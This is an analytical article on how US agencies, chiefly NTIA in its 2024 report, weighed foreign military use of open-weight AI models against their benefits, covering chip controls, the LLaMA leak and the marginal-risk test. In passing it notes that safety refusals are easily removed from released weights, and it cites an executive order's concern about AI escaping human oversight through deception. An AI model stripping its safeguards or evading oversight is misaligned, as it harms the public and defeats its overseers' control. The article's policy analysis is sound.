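# National-Security Reasoning in US Government Assessments of Open-Weight AI Models

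## Open-weight models and why they became a security question

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, alter and run on their own machines. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own or a partner's service. Since 2023 the US government has been considering whether American companies should stay free to publish the weights of powerful models, because rival militaries, above all China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use them too. The executive branch has repeatedly declined to restrict open models, though its reasons have changed. Leading members of Congress have instead wanted a reassessment and wider powers to control exports.

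Much of the work has fallen to three parts of the Commerce Department. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the main study of open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, under which the department can require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models. The White House sets overall policy, the Pentagon represents the military's interests, and congressional committees question the agencies and the companies.

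### Weights, release and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers used in the very long calculation that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer sets them through training, which involves running the model on many examples (trillions of fragments of text for a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot) and adjusting the weights until the outputs meet the developer's objective. NTIA cautioned in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that a model's architecture, training procedure and type of data also affect its performance. But the weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in files that cost next to nothing to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

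Developers differ in how much of their models they share. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers without access to the weights. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek offer the weights of their Llama and R1 models for download. Politicians and journalists often call such models "open source", but that term usually implies fewer restrictions and fuller disclosure. "Open-weight" is more exact for Llama, because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and does not publish the training code.

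Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task, such as legal drafting or working in a language that the original barely covered. According to NTIA, customizing a model typically takes much less technical knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and the gap will probably widen. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, but the developers set the terms and monitor the process.

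### What changes once the weights are public

NTIA named three consequences of releasing a model's weights. First, users can customize the model in ways the developer never planned. Second, the developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model. Third, users can run the model on their own or rented computers without sending any data to the developer. This privacy is a large part of the appeal for hospitals and banks, which have confidential records to protect, but a military laboratory gets it too.

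*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), a position paper whose 25 authors include researchers at Meta and at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives a similar list. It adds that developers could still arrange some monitoring with companies that host open models for paying customers, because those companies know which models they are running. NTIA likewise observed that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, which matters for legal tools such as takedown requests. Neither monitoring by hosts nor takedown requests would help much against a foreign state with its own data centers.

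Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Mistral AI released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Licence terms give a developer little control, and Kapoor and colleagues consider them hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. The developer also cannot fix a flaw in every copy, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix it for all users at once. For a government, this is mostly a problem of timing. NTIA pointed out that a restriction on publishing weights would work best on models that have not yet been widely released.

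Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and suspend abusers. The filters, monitoring and suspensions no longer apply when other people run the model themselves, and anyone who can modify the weights can also change the trained refusals. Users do get closed models to give forbidden answers through carefully worded prompts, but the operators of those models can at least notice and respond. NTIA found that the countermeasures these operators rely on do not work reliably for open weights.

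Developers have since tried to build protections that survive release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which leaving harmful material out of the training data was ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than adding defences after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that even versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

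Safeguards are probably a lesser concern when the user is a foreign army. Developers train models to refuse help with nerve agents or malware, but generally not with supply planning or summarizing long reports, so an army that wants those things has few safeguards to remove.

### How public weights bear on chip controls

Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips and the equipment for making them out of China. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, and its Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that advanced AI can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and has uses in electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce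 Secretary, tied the rules to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian technology to military needs. The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

The controls raise the cost of developing advanced models. NTIA wrote that, by limiting computing power, they also slow the development of advanced models with military applications. The US government is still extending them. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on chip sales to third-party data centers abroad, with new licence requirements for Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. CyberScoop reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the rule's stated purpose is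 to make it harder for companies from countries of concern (the government's term for states it treats as strategic adversaries) to train advanced models on American chips. CBS News, in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), quoted the bureau's concern that these companies could get around the existing limits by using chips remotely in third countries.

Published weights offer a way around the chip controls that does not involve buying or renting chips for training. A country needs chips both to train a model and to keep running it, and downloading the weights spares it the training. NTIA concluded that countries of concern would not have to invest as much in semiconductors and other hardware to obtain models of similar quality, and that open weights could therefore undercut the aims of the controls. Governments and companies in those countries could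 spend the savings elsewhere, and their engineers could study the design of the American models to improve their own. The controls would still have some force, since an army that wants to run a large model for many users at once needs a lot of hardware, but they would no longer restrict access to the products of training, which is the most expensive step.

How much an American release helps China depends on what Chinese developers can build without it. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, as particularly important providers of open-weight models, and said the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A PLA laboratory with access to good Chinese models gains less from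 another American release, but open models from any country are now closer to the frontier than they were in 2024.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Congress first confronted the issue over ordinary crime, not China. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was then the most powerful language model available to the public. In tests it matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its release strategy as a balance between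 responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

Sharing weights only with vetted researchers is the obvious compromise between open and closed release, but LLaMA's weights leaked within days of being shared this way. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce. One leak does not prove that such schemes always fail, especially since the vetting appeared minimal to the two senators quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

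Those senators were Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, the chair and the ranking member of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Their U.S. Senate letter (2023), dated 6 June, went to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with nine questions and a deadline of 15 June. They wanted to know:

- what risk assessments Meta had made before the release, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria;
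- what Meta had done since the leak to track the model and limit the damage;
- whether it had considered safer arrangements, such as access through an API;
- whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to publish;
- whether it had trained LLaMA on its customers' data.

The senators complained that Meta had apparently published a powerful tool without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They were concerned about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and breaches of privacy. As an example, they wrote that LLaMA had produced a note in which the writer poses as someone's son and begs for money, a request ChatGPT had refused. They did not ask Meta to withdraw the model, which they recognized would "always be available to bad actors", and they granted that open release helps researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. The letter contains nothing about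 China or any country's armed forces.

The Senate letter about the LLaMA leak did not change Meta's course. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. In the same article, experts called the letter a danger to open-source AI. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described further plans for open release.

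### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It supplied the legal term around which the later debate turned. Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model with training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), at least tens of billions of parameters, and uses across a wide range of contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such dangers:

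- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks, by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses, which is sensible given how poorly safeguards survive release. The size threshold has held up less well. NTIA, which interpreted it as 10 billion parameters, noted that many highly capable open models fall below it and that newer techniques let small models match older, larger ones. Under that interpretation, the smallest LLaMA model would have fallen outside the definition because of its size alone.

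Section 4.6 of Biden's executive order dealt with dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available. He cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", including the removal of safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce, working through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with policy recommendations. The order put no limit on publishing weights, but another section required companies developing dual-use foundation models to tell the government who held the weights and what protected them from theft.

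NTIA introduced the subject of foreign armed forces, which appears neither among the three examples nor in section 4.6. The agency received 332 public comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. A separate chapter on geopolitics weighed military use by countries of concern against the benefits to American influence and alliances. In an accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised monitoring for emerging risks and not restricting the open weights then available. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

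## How the 2024 NTIA report weighed foreign military use against the benefits

NTIA based its report largely on outside input. It began with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 21 February, which gave the public until 27 March to answer about forty questions. In several questions about foreign powers, NTIA asked whether states could use public weights in new ways to threaten defense or infrastructure, how that danger compared with the danger from closed models, and how the spread of open models could support American national security. NTIA partly answered the question about benefits in the request itself, writing that open models give individuals and civil society groups tools to resist authoritarian regimes, which furthers US foreign policy goals.

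Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, addressed the same questions on 21 March in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the speech, *National Security and Open Weight Models* (Davidson, 2024), he said the agency had already learned to compare the risks of open weights with those of closed models and widely available information. NTIA had therefore settled on its main basis for judging risk six days before the comment period closed. Gina Raimondo also moderated a roundtable where developers, civil society groups and academics discussed national security among other subjects, according to the Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models*.

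Before publishing its report on 30 July 2024, NTIA collected the 332 comments, held two public events and ran several listening sessions. Davidson told Axios that the agency had spoken with other governments (*NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate*, 2024). NTIA also had to consult the Secretary of State, whose department deals with the allies discussed in the report.

### The marginal-risk test

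Marginal risk is the risk that releasing weights adds beyond that of closed models, other technology and models already released. The idea came from academic work, including that of Kapoor and colleagues. A comment hosted by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, defined it as the increase in risk relative to closed models or to existing technology such as search engines. NTIA kept both comparisons and added one with weights already in circulation. A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

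- **It differs between open and closed models.** If anyone could do the same damage through a developer's API, the damage is no reason to treat open weights differently.
- **It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology and for AI models outside that definition**, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This excludes any harm that a search engine or a small model makes equally easy.
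- **It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already public.** This excludes harm that people can do with models they have already downloaded, since no rule can call those back. NTIA thought this condition mattered most for policies that restrict publication.

The report applied the same conditions to benefits. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit. It added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

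Suppose a PLA laboratory wants a model to summarize intercepted messages. Open weights would help, because using a closed American model would mean sending the messages to an American company, which could read them and close the account. But older search and translation software might do part of the job, and a model with 7 billion parameters might do most of it. If Llama 2, the open model Meta released in 2023, already does the job well, the next American release adds only its improvement over Llama 2. The marginal risk of that release is the risk it adds beyond what these existing tools already make possible, and it could be small even if the laboratory's work is dangerous.

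The report compares each new model with earlier releases. If each model is only slightly better than the one before, no single release adds much risk, though ten together may add a lot. The baseline also includes open models from any country, so a good Chinese release lowers the marginal risk of the next American one. That baseline seems right for judging whether an American restriction would achieve anything, but it is less helpful for estimating how much American releases have contributed to Chinese military AI overall.

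Commenters widely accepted the method. NTIA's endnotes quote support for it from Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, and from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was worried about biological models. Commenters disagreed about what the method would show. Databricks, a company that releases open models, wrote that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that open weights should be allowed even at the frontier. One of the two main recommendations in Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) was to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

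### What countries of concern could gain

NTIA's chapter on foreign powers, *Geopolitical Considerations* (pages 19 to 23 of the printed report), begins with a largely non-military risk. If some countries ban open weights and others allow them, those with bans will have to block foreign websites that host models, which will split the internet further. Countries with stricter rules may also end up writing the standards that others copy. NTIA thought that either releasing or restricting American weights could have unpredictable effects of this kind, so the risk does not favor either policy.

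NTIA then considered countries of concern, starting with the money they would save on training. Companies could spend the savings on better products and marketing, and governments could spend them on educating engineers or on other technologies. NTIA thought this might let some countries build advanced technology industries that they could not have built otherwise.

NTIA received a real example of foreign developers learning from a model's design in a comment by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on defense. Withers (2024) reported in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models to a similar level. Withers thought that such insights can matter for longer than the weights, which become less useful as better ones appear.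 A ban on publishing weights would not stop foreign developers from learning this way if developers kept describing their methods in papers, although releasing the weights always reveals the architecture too.

NTIA next listed military and intelligence uses that foreign researchers could explore: signal detection, target recognition, data processing, strategic decision making, combat simulation, transportation, signal jamming, weapon coordination and drone swarms. It said open models suit such work because they are cheap and can run in places with poor network connections. A language model like Llama is a plausible tool for processing data or helping a staff officer compare options, but a less obvious one for jamming radio signals or steering a swarm of drones, which mostly call for other kinds of software. NTIA did not rank the uses by how much an open language model would help.

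NTIA raised the possibility that better open models would eventually let countries of concern build adaptive agents and coordinated weapon systems. It suggested that these countries could also divide the work, with one developing a specialized model for chemical or biological weapons and another a model for disinformation.

The chapter also covers the two risks described earlier, that American developers cannot see what a foreign laboratory does with the weights and that open weights weaken the chip controls. Withers made the second point more sharply, noting that when the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls in 2023, it named dual-use foundation models among the systems that motivated the new rules. Publishing the weights of a model with the capabilities that concerned the Bureau would therefore risk directly undermining the purpose of the controls.

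Advocates of open models disputed the premise that adversaries want American models at all. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argued in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* that the Chinese government fears American code may contain security exploits aimed at China, and that it wants more control than an open American model would give it. They added that China, Iran and North Korea can train their own models. The later success of DeepSeek and Alibaba shows that China can. The claim that China is wary of American models has held up less well, at least for companies. Many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Trivedi and Meysenburg themselves cited a Microsoft report that China and other adversary governments were using ChatGPT, which fits poorly with the idea that they avoid American models.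 The argument may still partly hold for the PLA, since an army has more reason than a company to worry about hidden flaws.

### State-linked hackers and the "unknown" verdict

NTIA's one concrete case of adversaries using American models against American interests, the ChatGPT episode, involved closed models. OpenAI (2024) reported in its comment that it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI took this as an argument for keeping some models closed. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

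NTIA reported OpenAI's argument but concluded instead that, since the hackers had used closed models, adversaries might use them even when open models are available. If they do, open weights add less risk, because the test compares them with what adversaries can get anyway.

NTIA's inference is the weaker of the two. OpenAI could find these groups only because they used its servers, and it could not have detected a group running an open model on its own machines. The case is therefore little evidence of which kind of model adversaries prefer. Hackers and armies also have different needs. A hacker who wants help with a script loses little when OpenAI closes the account, but an army that built its planning software on an American company's service could lose access at any moment and would reveal its plans to the company while using it. OpenAI's argument is sound but limited, and the company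 had a commercial interest in making it because it sells access to closed models. It did not ask for a ban on open release, and wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed models.

NTIA ended its discussion of risk by calling the marginal risk that open models pose to military and intelligence research "unknown". It also did not know how much American open models support AI development in countries of concern, for military or civilian purposes. It was uncertain whether such a country gains more from using these models or from its own research, and the answer would depend on the country.

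NTIA reached firmer conclusions when it applied the same test to other risks. It found that open models had increased the risk from AI-generated child sexual abuse material, compared with both closed models and older technology, and cited researchers who had documented the growth in such images. It made an exception to the test here, because the image generators involved had far fewer than 10 billion parameters. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered more help than information on the internet. It cited a red-team study by the research organization RAND, in which people play the part of attackers. NTIA cited no comparable exercise for military planning. Its "unknown" verdict on military use partly reflects how little anyone had been able to observe, and does not mean that NTIA found the risk to be low.

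### What the United States could gain

NTIA's case for a geopolitical benefit rested mainly on foreign adoption of American open models. A country that wants its own AI industry needs data centers, software, trained people and a start-up culture, all of which take years and a lot of money. If a good American open model is available, foreign governments and companies may decide not to build a rival. Their engineers would then write software for American models, which would help the United States set global norms for AI, including norms that protect human rights.

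The second part of NTIA's case was that many allies wanted an open AI ecosystem. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively support open models. NTIA argued that cooperation with these "like-minded partners" would deepen existing ties. The partners could also promote open models to other countries, particularly developing ones, which might then use models from countries of concern less, "if at all". NTIA also hoped that products built on American models would be more likely to uphold democratic values, but conceded that this was "not a given".

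Several commenters made broader versions of this argument. Trivedi and Meysenburg expected most democracies to take a similar approach to open models, and wanted the United States to align with the European Union, India, Brazil and Japan. In their view, diverging from these partners would fragment the global economy and waste a chance to isolate China and Russia, whose governments need tight control over AI. They also warned that if open models became essential to cybersecurity and defense, holding back their development would damage American capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared the issue to past disputes over encryption. It argued that restrictions would make American companies less competitive without reducing the risk, and it wanted US officials to defend open models abroad.

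NTIA's list of geopolitical benefits omits an obvious one, the US military's own use of open models. Trivedi and Meysenburg noted that the Defense Department relies heavily on open-source components in its cyber and weapons systems. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* treats the dispute over open models as a litmus test in a wider discussion of how commercial regulation could affect defense production. The Pentagon and the PLA both have secret data, which gives them good reason to want models they can run on their own machines. Including this benefit would have let NTIA weigh foreign military use more directly against US military use.

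### The evidence in the endnotes

Most of NTIA's statements about military use describe what countries of concern "could" do, but it also wrote that some foreign actors "are already experimenting with this type of AI military and intelligence research". It gave no source for this claim. The nearest endnote, number 85, is attached to the preceding list of military uses and cites a 2021 article by István Szabadföldi in the *Land Forces Academy Review* on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. The article predates the first LLaMA models, so it cannot be evidence that anyone has used them or their successors.

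The sentence is also ambiguous. If "this type" of research means military AI in general, hardly anyone would dispute the claim. If it means military work with open American models, the claim was important in July 2024, but readers could not check it. NTIA may have had information that it could not publish, but it did not indicate this. One such case, a Llama-based tool called ChatBIT from Chinese military researchers, drew public attention only later that year.

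The other notes on risk are better, though most of them are about companies:

- Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* supports the claim that American open models were ahead of most foreign closed ones.
- A 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues supports the claim that developers can learn from open models, and Withers's comment supplies the Llama example.
- A *New York Times* article of February 2024 about China's dependence on American technology supports the claim that open weights reduce the need to invest in chips.
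- OpenAI's comment supports the passage on state-linked hackers.

Together, these sources make a reasonable case that Chinese developers were benefiting from American open models, but they offer much weaker evidence connecting those developers to the PLA. NTIA made that connection by pointing out that the technology has both civilian and military uses, which is true but does not show how much the PLA had gained.

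### Whether the benefits met the same standard

NTIA gave even less evidence for the benefits. It attached seven endnotes to the geopolitical risks and one to the geopolitical benefits. That endnote supports a general statement that coordinating with partners will help manage the risks of AI. It quotes RAND on the need to consider which foreign actors could re-create a model before trying to control it, and the Connected Health Initiative, an industry group, on international harmonization. NTIA cited nothing to show that open release increases the adoption of American models, that the five economies it named wanted American models in particular, or that developing countries would turn away from Chinese ones. France, for instance, is home to Mistral AI, so its support for open models is partly support for a competitor of American companies.

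NTIA was also less cautious in its wording. It wrote that cooperation with the five partners "would only serve to deepen ties" and that, with more coordination, more adoption "will take place" in developing countries. This is surprising because NTIA was careful about benefits in other chapters. For example, it wrote that the net gain for research from open weights might be limited, since scientists also need computing power and training data.

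More importantly, NTIA did not apply its own three conditions to the benefits. Allies can already use American closed models through an API, and NTIA acknowledged that these were more powerful than the open ones, so part of the gain in adoption and influence would come without releasing any weights. Earlier releases also reduce the added benefit of a new model as well as the added risk. If Llama 2 is already public, a new American open model gives a start-up in Manila only its improvements over Llama 2, just as it does a laboratory in Beijing. NTIA could have argued that allies gain more from each improvement than adversaries do, but it would have needed evidence.

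NTIA treated foreign developers' use of American models in place of training their own as a risk when the developers were Chinese, because it saved them money, but as a benefit when they were in a friendly country, because they came to depend on American technology. Withers pointed out that China could become dependent too. With easy access to American models, he argued, adversaries might neglect their own research, and cutting them off might speed it up. He suggested that, for as long as it kept its lead, the United States could encourage the spread of models close to or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. NTIA cited his comment for the Llama example but did not take up this idea in the chapter.

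Withers disputed NTIA's list of benefits, writing that widely available weights "do not differentially bolster" American national security because foreigners can use them as freely as Americans. He thought adversaries gain more in some ways, because they start from weaker models, face chip controls, and have more use for a model without restrictions or monitoring. This is a serious objection from a national-security specialist, and the chapter contains no direct answer to it. The objection does not show that open release is a net loss, however, since allies also start from weaker models and the United States may gain when they catch up.

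Later events count against the hope that American open models would keep Chinese ones out of use. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) described Washington as weighing restrictions on Chinese models, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that people should use excellent open-source models. This does not refute NTIA, since Chinese models might have spread even further without American competition, but it suggests that the benefit deserved more scrutiny than it got.

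The weak evidence for the benefits is less of a problem for NTIA's overall conclusion because NTIA did not claim that the benefits outweighed the risks. It wrote that models were changing too fast to tell whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the benefits, and that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) nevertheless welcomed the report for recognizing that open models can serve US geopolitical interests.

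### Judging models that do not yet exist

NTIA acknowledged a deeper problem with its test, which requires estimating how much risk a future release would add. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results provide a baseline but are of little help in predicting what the next model will do. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

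The test does not say whether the government must prove a model's marginal risk before restricting it or the developer must prove that a release adds no serious risk. This choice matters a great deal when the verdict is "unknown", because the government would rarely be able to act in time under the first rule and developers would rarely be able to publish under the second. NTIA chose to leave publication unrestricted while it recommended monitoring. Davidson explained to Axios that "we don't have the capability today" to measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely.

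One partial way around the problem is to look at the best closed models, since open models tend to match them after some delay. In comments to NTIA, the Center for AI Policy put this delay at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, argued that the gap was closing, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought that no general estimate was possible. Withers expected that rising costs, greater secrecy and a shortage of good data might widen the gap. The early 2026 finding that the best open models were less than a year behind suggests that the gap had not widened much, if at all, by then.

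Developers can also test a model before they release it. OpenAI proposed that tests of open models should include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, such as fine-tuning, but only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop. Withers added that a state may have secret data that outside testers lack. For example, a government with a private collection of software exploits could fine-tune an open model into a much better tool for cyberattacks than the published tests suggest.

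Testers can measure how well a model summarizes reports or recognizes vehicles in photographs, but even a very good test cannot show on its own how much the model helps the PLA. That also depends on what the PLA's laboratories could do with Chinese models and their own software, what data they have, and whether PLA officers trust the results. Assessing these factors requires intelligence about the PLA.

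## Why the NTIA report chose monitoring over restriction

NTIA could not tell whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the benefits, but President Biden had asked for policy recommendations as well as an assessment. The agency compared three policies: restricting the availability of model weights, monitoring the models while keeping the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, while leaving the government free to restrict some future models.

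### The three policies

The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's report sets out the pros and cons of each policy. Milder restrictions include requiring an agency to approve a model's licence terms before release, or requiring a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and watches for harm. Stricter forms include licences for firms that receive the weights, export controls, a ban on wide distribution, and limits on access even through an API. The main argument for all of these restrictions is that they would make it harder for malicious users to adapt a powerful model. NTIA gave the example of models trained on biological data, and added that limits on the most advanced open models could make it harder for countries of concern to build on them.

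The drawbacks of restriction that the NTIA lists mostly affect research. Outsiders can examine a model more closely when they have its weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, cited researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. A badly drafted restriction could also fail to cover harmful uses. For example, a rule for models above 10 billion parameters would not cover the image generators that people use to make child sexual abuse material. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

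Monitoring would mean continuously testing both open and closed models and collecting information from developers, hosting platforms and independent auditors. NTIA favored monitoring because it gives the government time to hire staff and build expertise, allows responses aimed at specific risks, and preserves the benefits of open release in the meantime. The agency acknowledged that monitoring many sectors would cost the government a lot, that the obligations would be hardest on small companies, and that compulsory disclosure might expose proprietary information. If the government did it badly, it could spend the money without reducing the risks much. NTIA also listed continued innovation in countries of concern as a drawback, since they could keep downloading American models during the monitoring.

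To accept or promote openness, the government could either leave developers alone, as it largely did with the early internet, or support open models with subsidies, procurement rules and favourable regulation. Leaving developers alone would burden them least, and NTIA thought encouraging openness might help universities regain some of the ground they have lost to companies in AI research. But it objected that the government would learn less about the risks and be less able to reduce them. If an open model created new biological or cyber threats, users "from foreign nations to amateur technologists" could exploit it.

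Besides monitoring, NTIA's final recommendation included government support for openness where that would increase its benefits. NTIA mentioned subsidies for open models and named the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power, as a promising example.

The NTIA report found insufficient evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. Officials and journalists made this finding sound more favorable to open models than it was. NTIA's fact sheet described the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. O'Brien (2024) wrote in the Associated Press article *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* that the White House was coming out in favor of open-source AI. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, the agency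 had found that the weights should be public. Davidson told O'Brien that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and that the report took "a more balanced view".

### National-security arguments against restriction

Four of the arguments against restriction concern national security, and some are much stronger than others.

NTIA predicted that restrictions could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. If an American developer moved to France and published its models there, for example, the United States would lose the company and much of its own influence over who gets the weights. This is plausible, but the agency attached no endnote to the prediction and gave no example of a company that had left or threatened to leave. It also conceded that targeted restrictions might do less harm than broad ones. A rule covering only the few most capable models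 would affect a handful of large companies, which would probably find it hard to move their data centers and staff.

In the same sentence, NTIA warned that restrictions could "enhance adversary and competitor capabilities", but did not explain how. Presumably rivals would attract some of the people and money, or foreign models would fill the gap left by American ones. But NTIA had listed the opposite effect among the pros of restriction, saying it could limit what countries of concern are able to develop. Both effects could occur at once, and the agency did not estimate which would be larger, so its comparison of policies does not show whether restriction would help or hurt the PLA.

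Other countries may release similar models even if the United States restricts its own, in which case, NTIA wrote, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". This argument is weaker when American models are ahead. In July 2024, many American open models were still ahead of most foreign ones, so withholding the next American model would probably have kept its capabilities from a PLA laboratory until foreign developers caught up. The argument is stronger now that Chinese companies publish good open models of their own.

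The last argument, which NTIA makes in its *Recommendations* chapter, is that prohibiting releases now would limit the "crucial evidence-gathering" that a later decision would need. This is a good argument for technical questions, because researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, how easily its safeguards can be removed and what fine-tuning adds. It is much weaker for foreign military use. Developers cannot observe such use, so releasing another model produces little evidence about it unless the foreign laboratory publishes its work.

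### Collect, evaluate, act

The recommended procedure has three steps:

1. **Collect evidence** about the capabilities, risks and benefits of present and future open models, and about how far they trail closed ones.
2. **Evaluate the evidence** by comparing indicators of risk with specified thresholds.
3. **Act on the evaluation**, where appropriate, with measures aimed at the particular risk.

NTIA wanted the government to keep a portfolio of risk cases, including unlikely ones. Each case would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy a material needed for a weapon. Officials would consider intervening when an indicator reached its threshold. They would take into account the benefits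 of open models and the difficulty of enforcing a restriction when setting the thresholds.

Much of the evidence would come from developers. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and assessments of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. Executive Order 14110 already required some developers to report the results of red-team tests, and the US AI Safety Institute planned to test leading models before and after deployment. NTIA also asked the government to define which open models should be tested before release, and to publish the results as far as possible. NTIA did not specify what should happen if a developer skipped the tests.

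Officials would also need a better way to decide which models to watch. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, though only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. NTIA suggested ten factors, including the number of parameters. Two others matter for military use: whether the training data is confidential or hard to reproduce, and how many people and organizations use the model.

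### Leading indicators and the policymaking runway

A leading indicator is a sign of a risk, benefit or capability that open models do not have yet but will have later. These signs are especially important for open models because harm is hard to undo once the weights are released. The most obvious leading indicator is the performance of closed models. NTIA expected open models to match the behavior and performance of leading closed models "within months or years", so it prioritized auditing closed models that were ahead of the best open ones.

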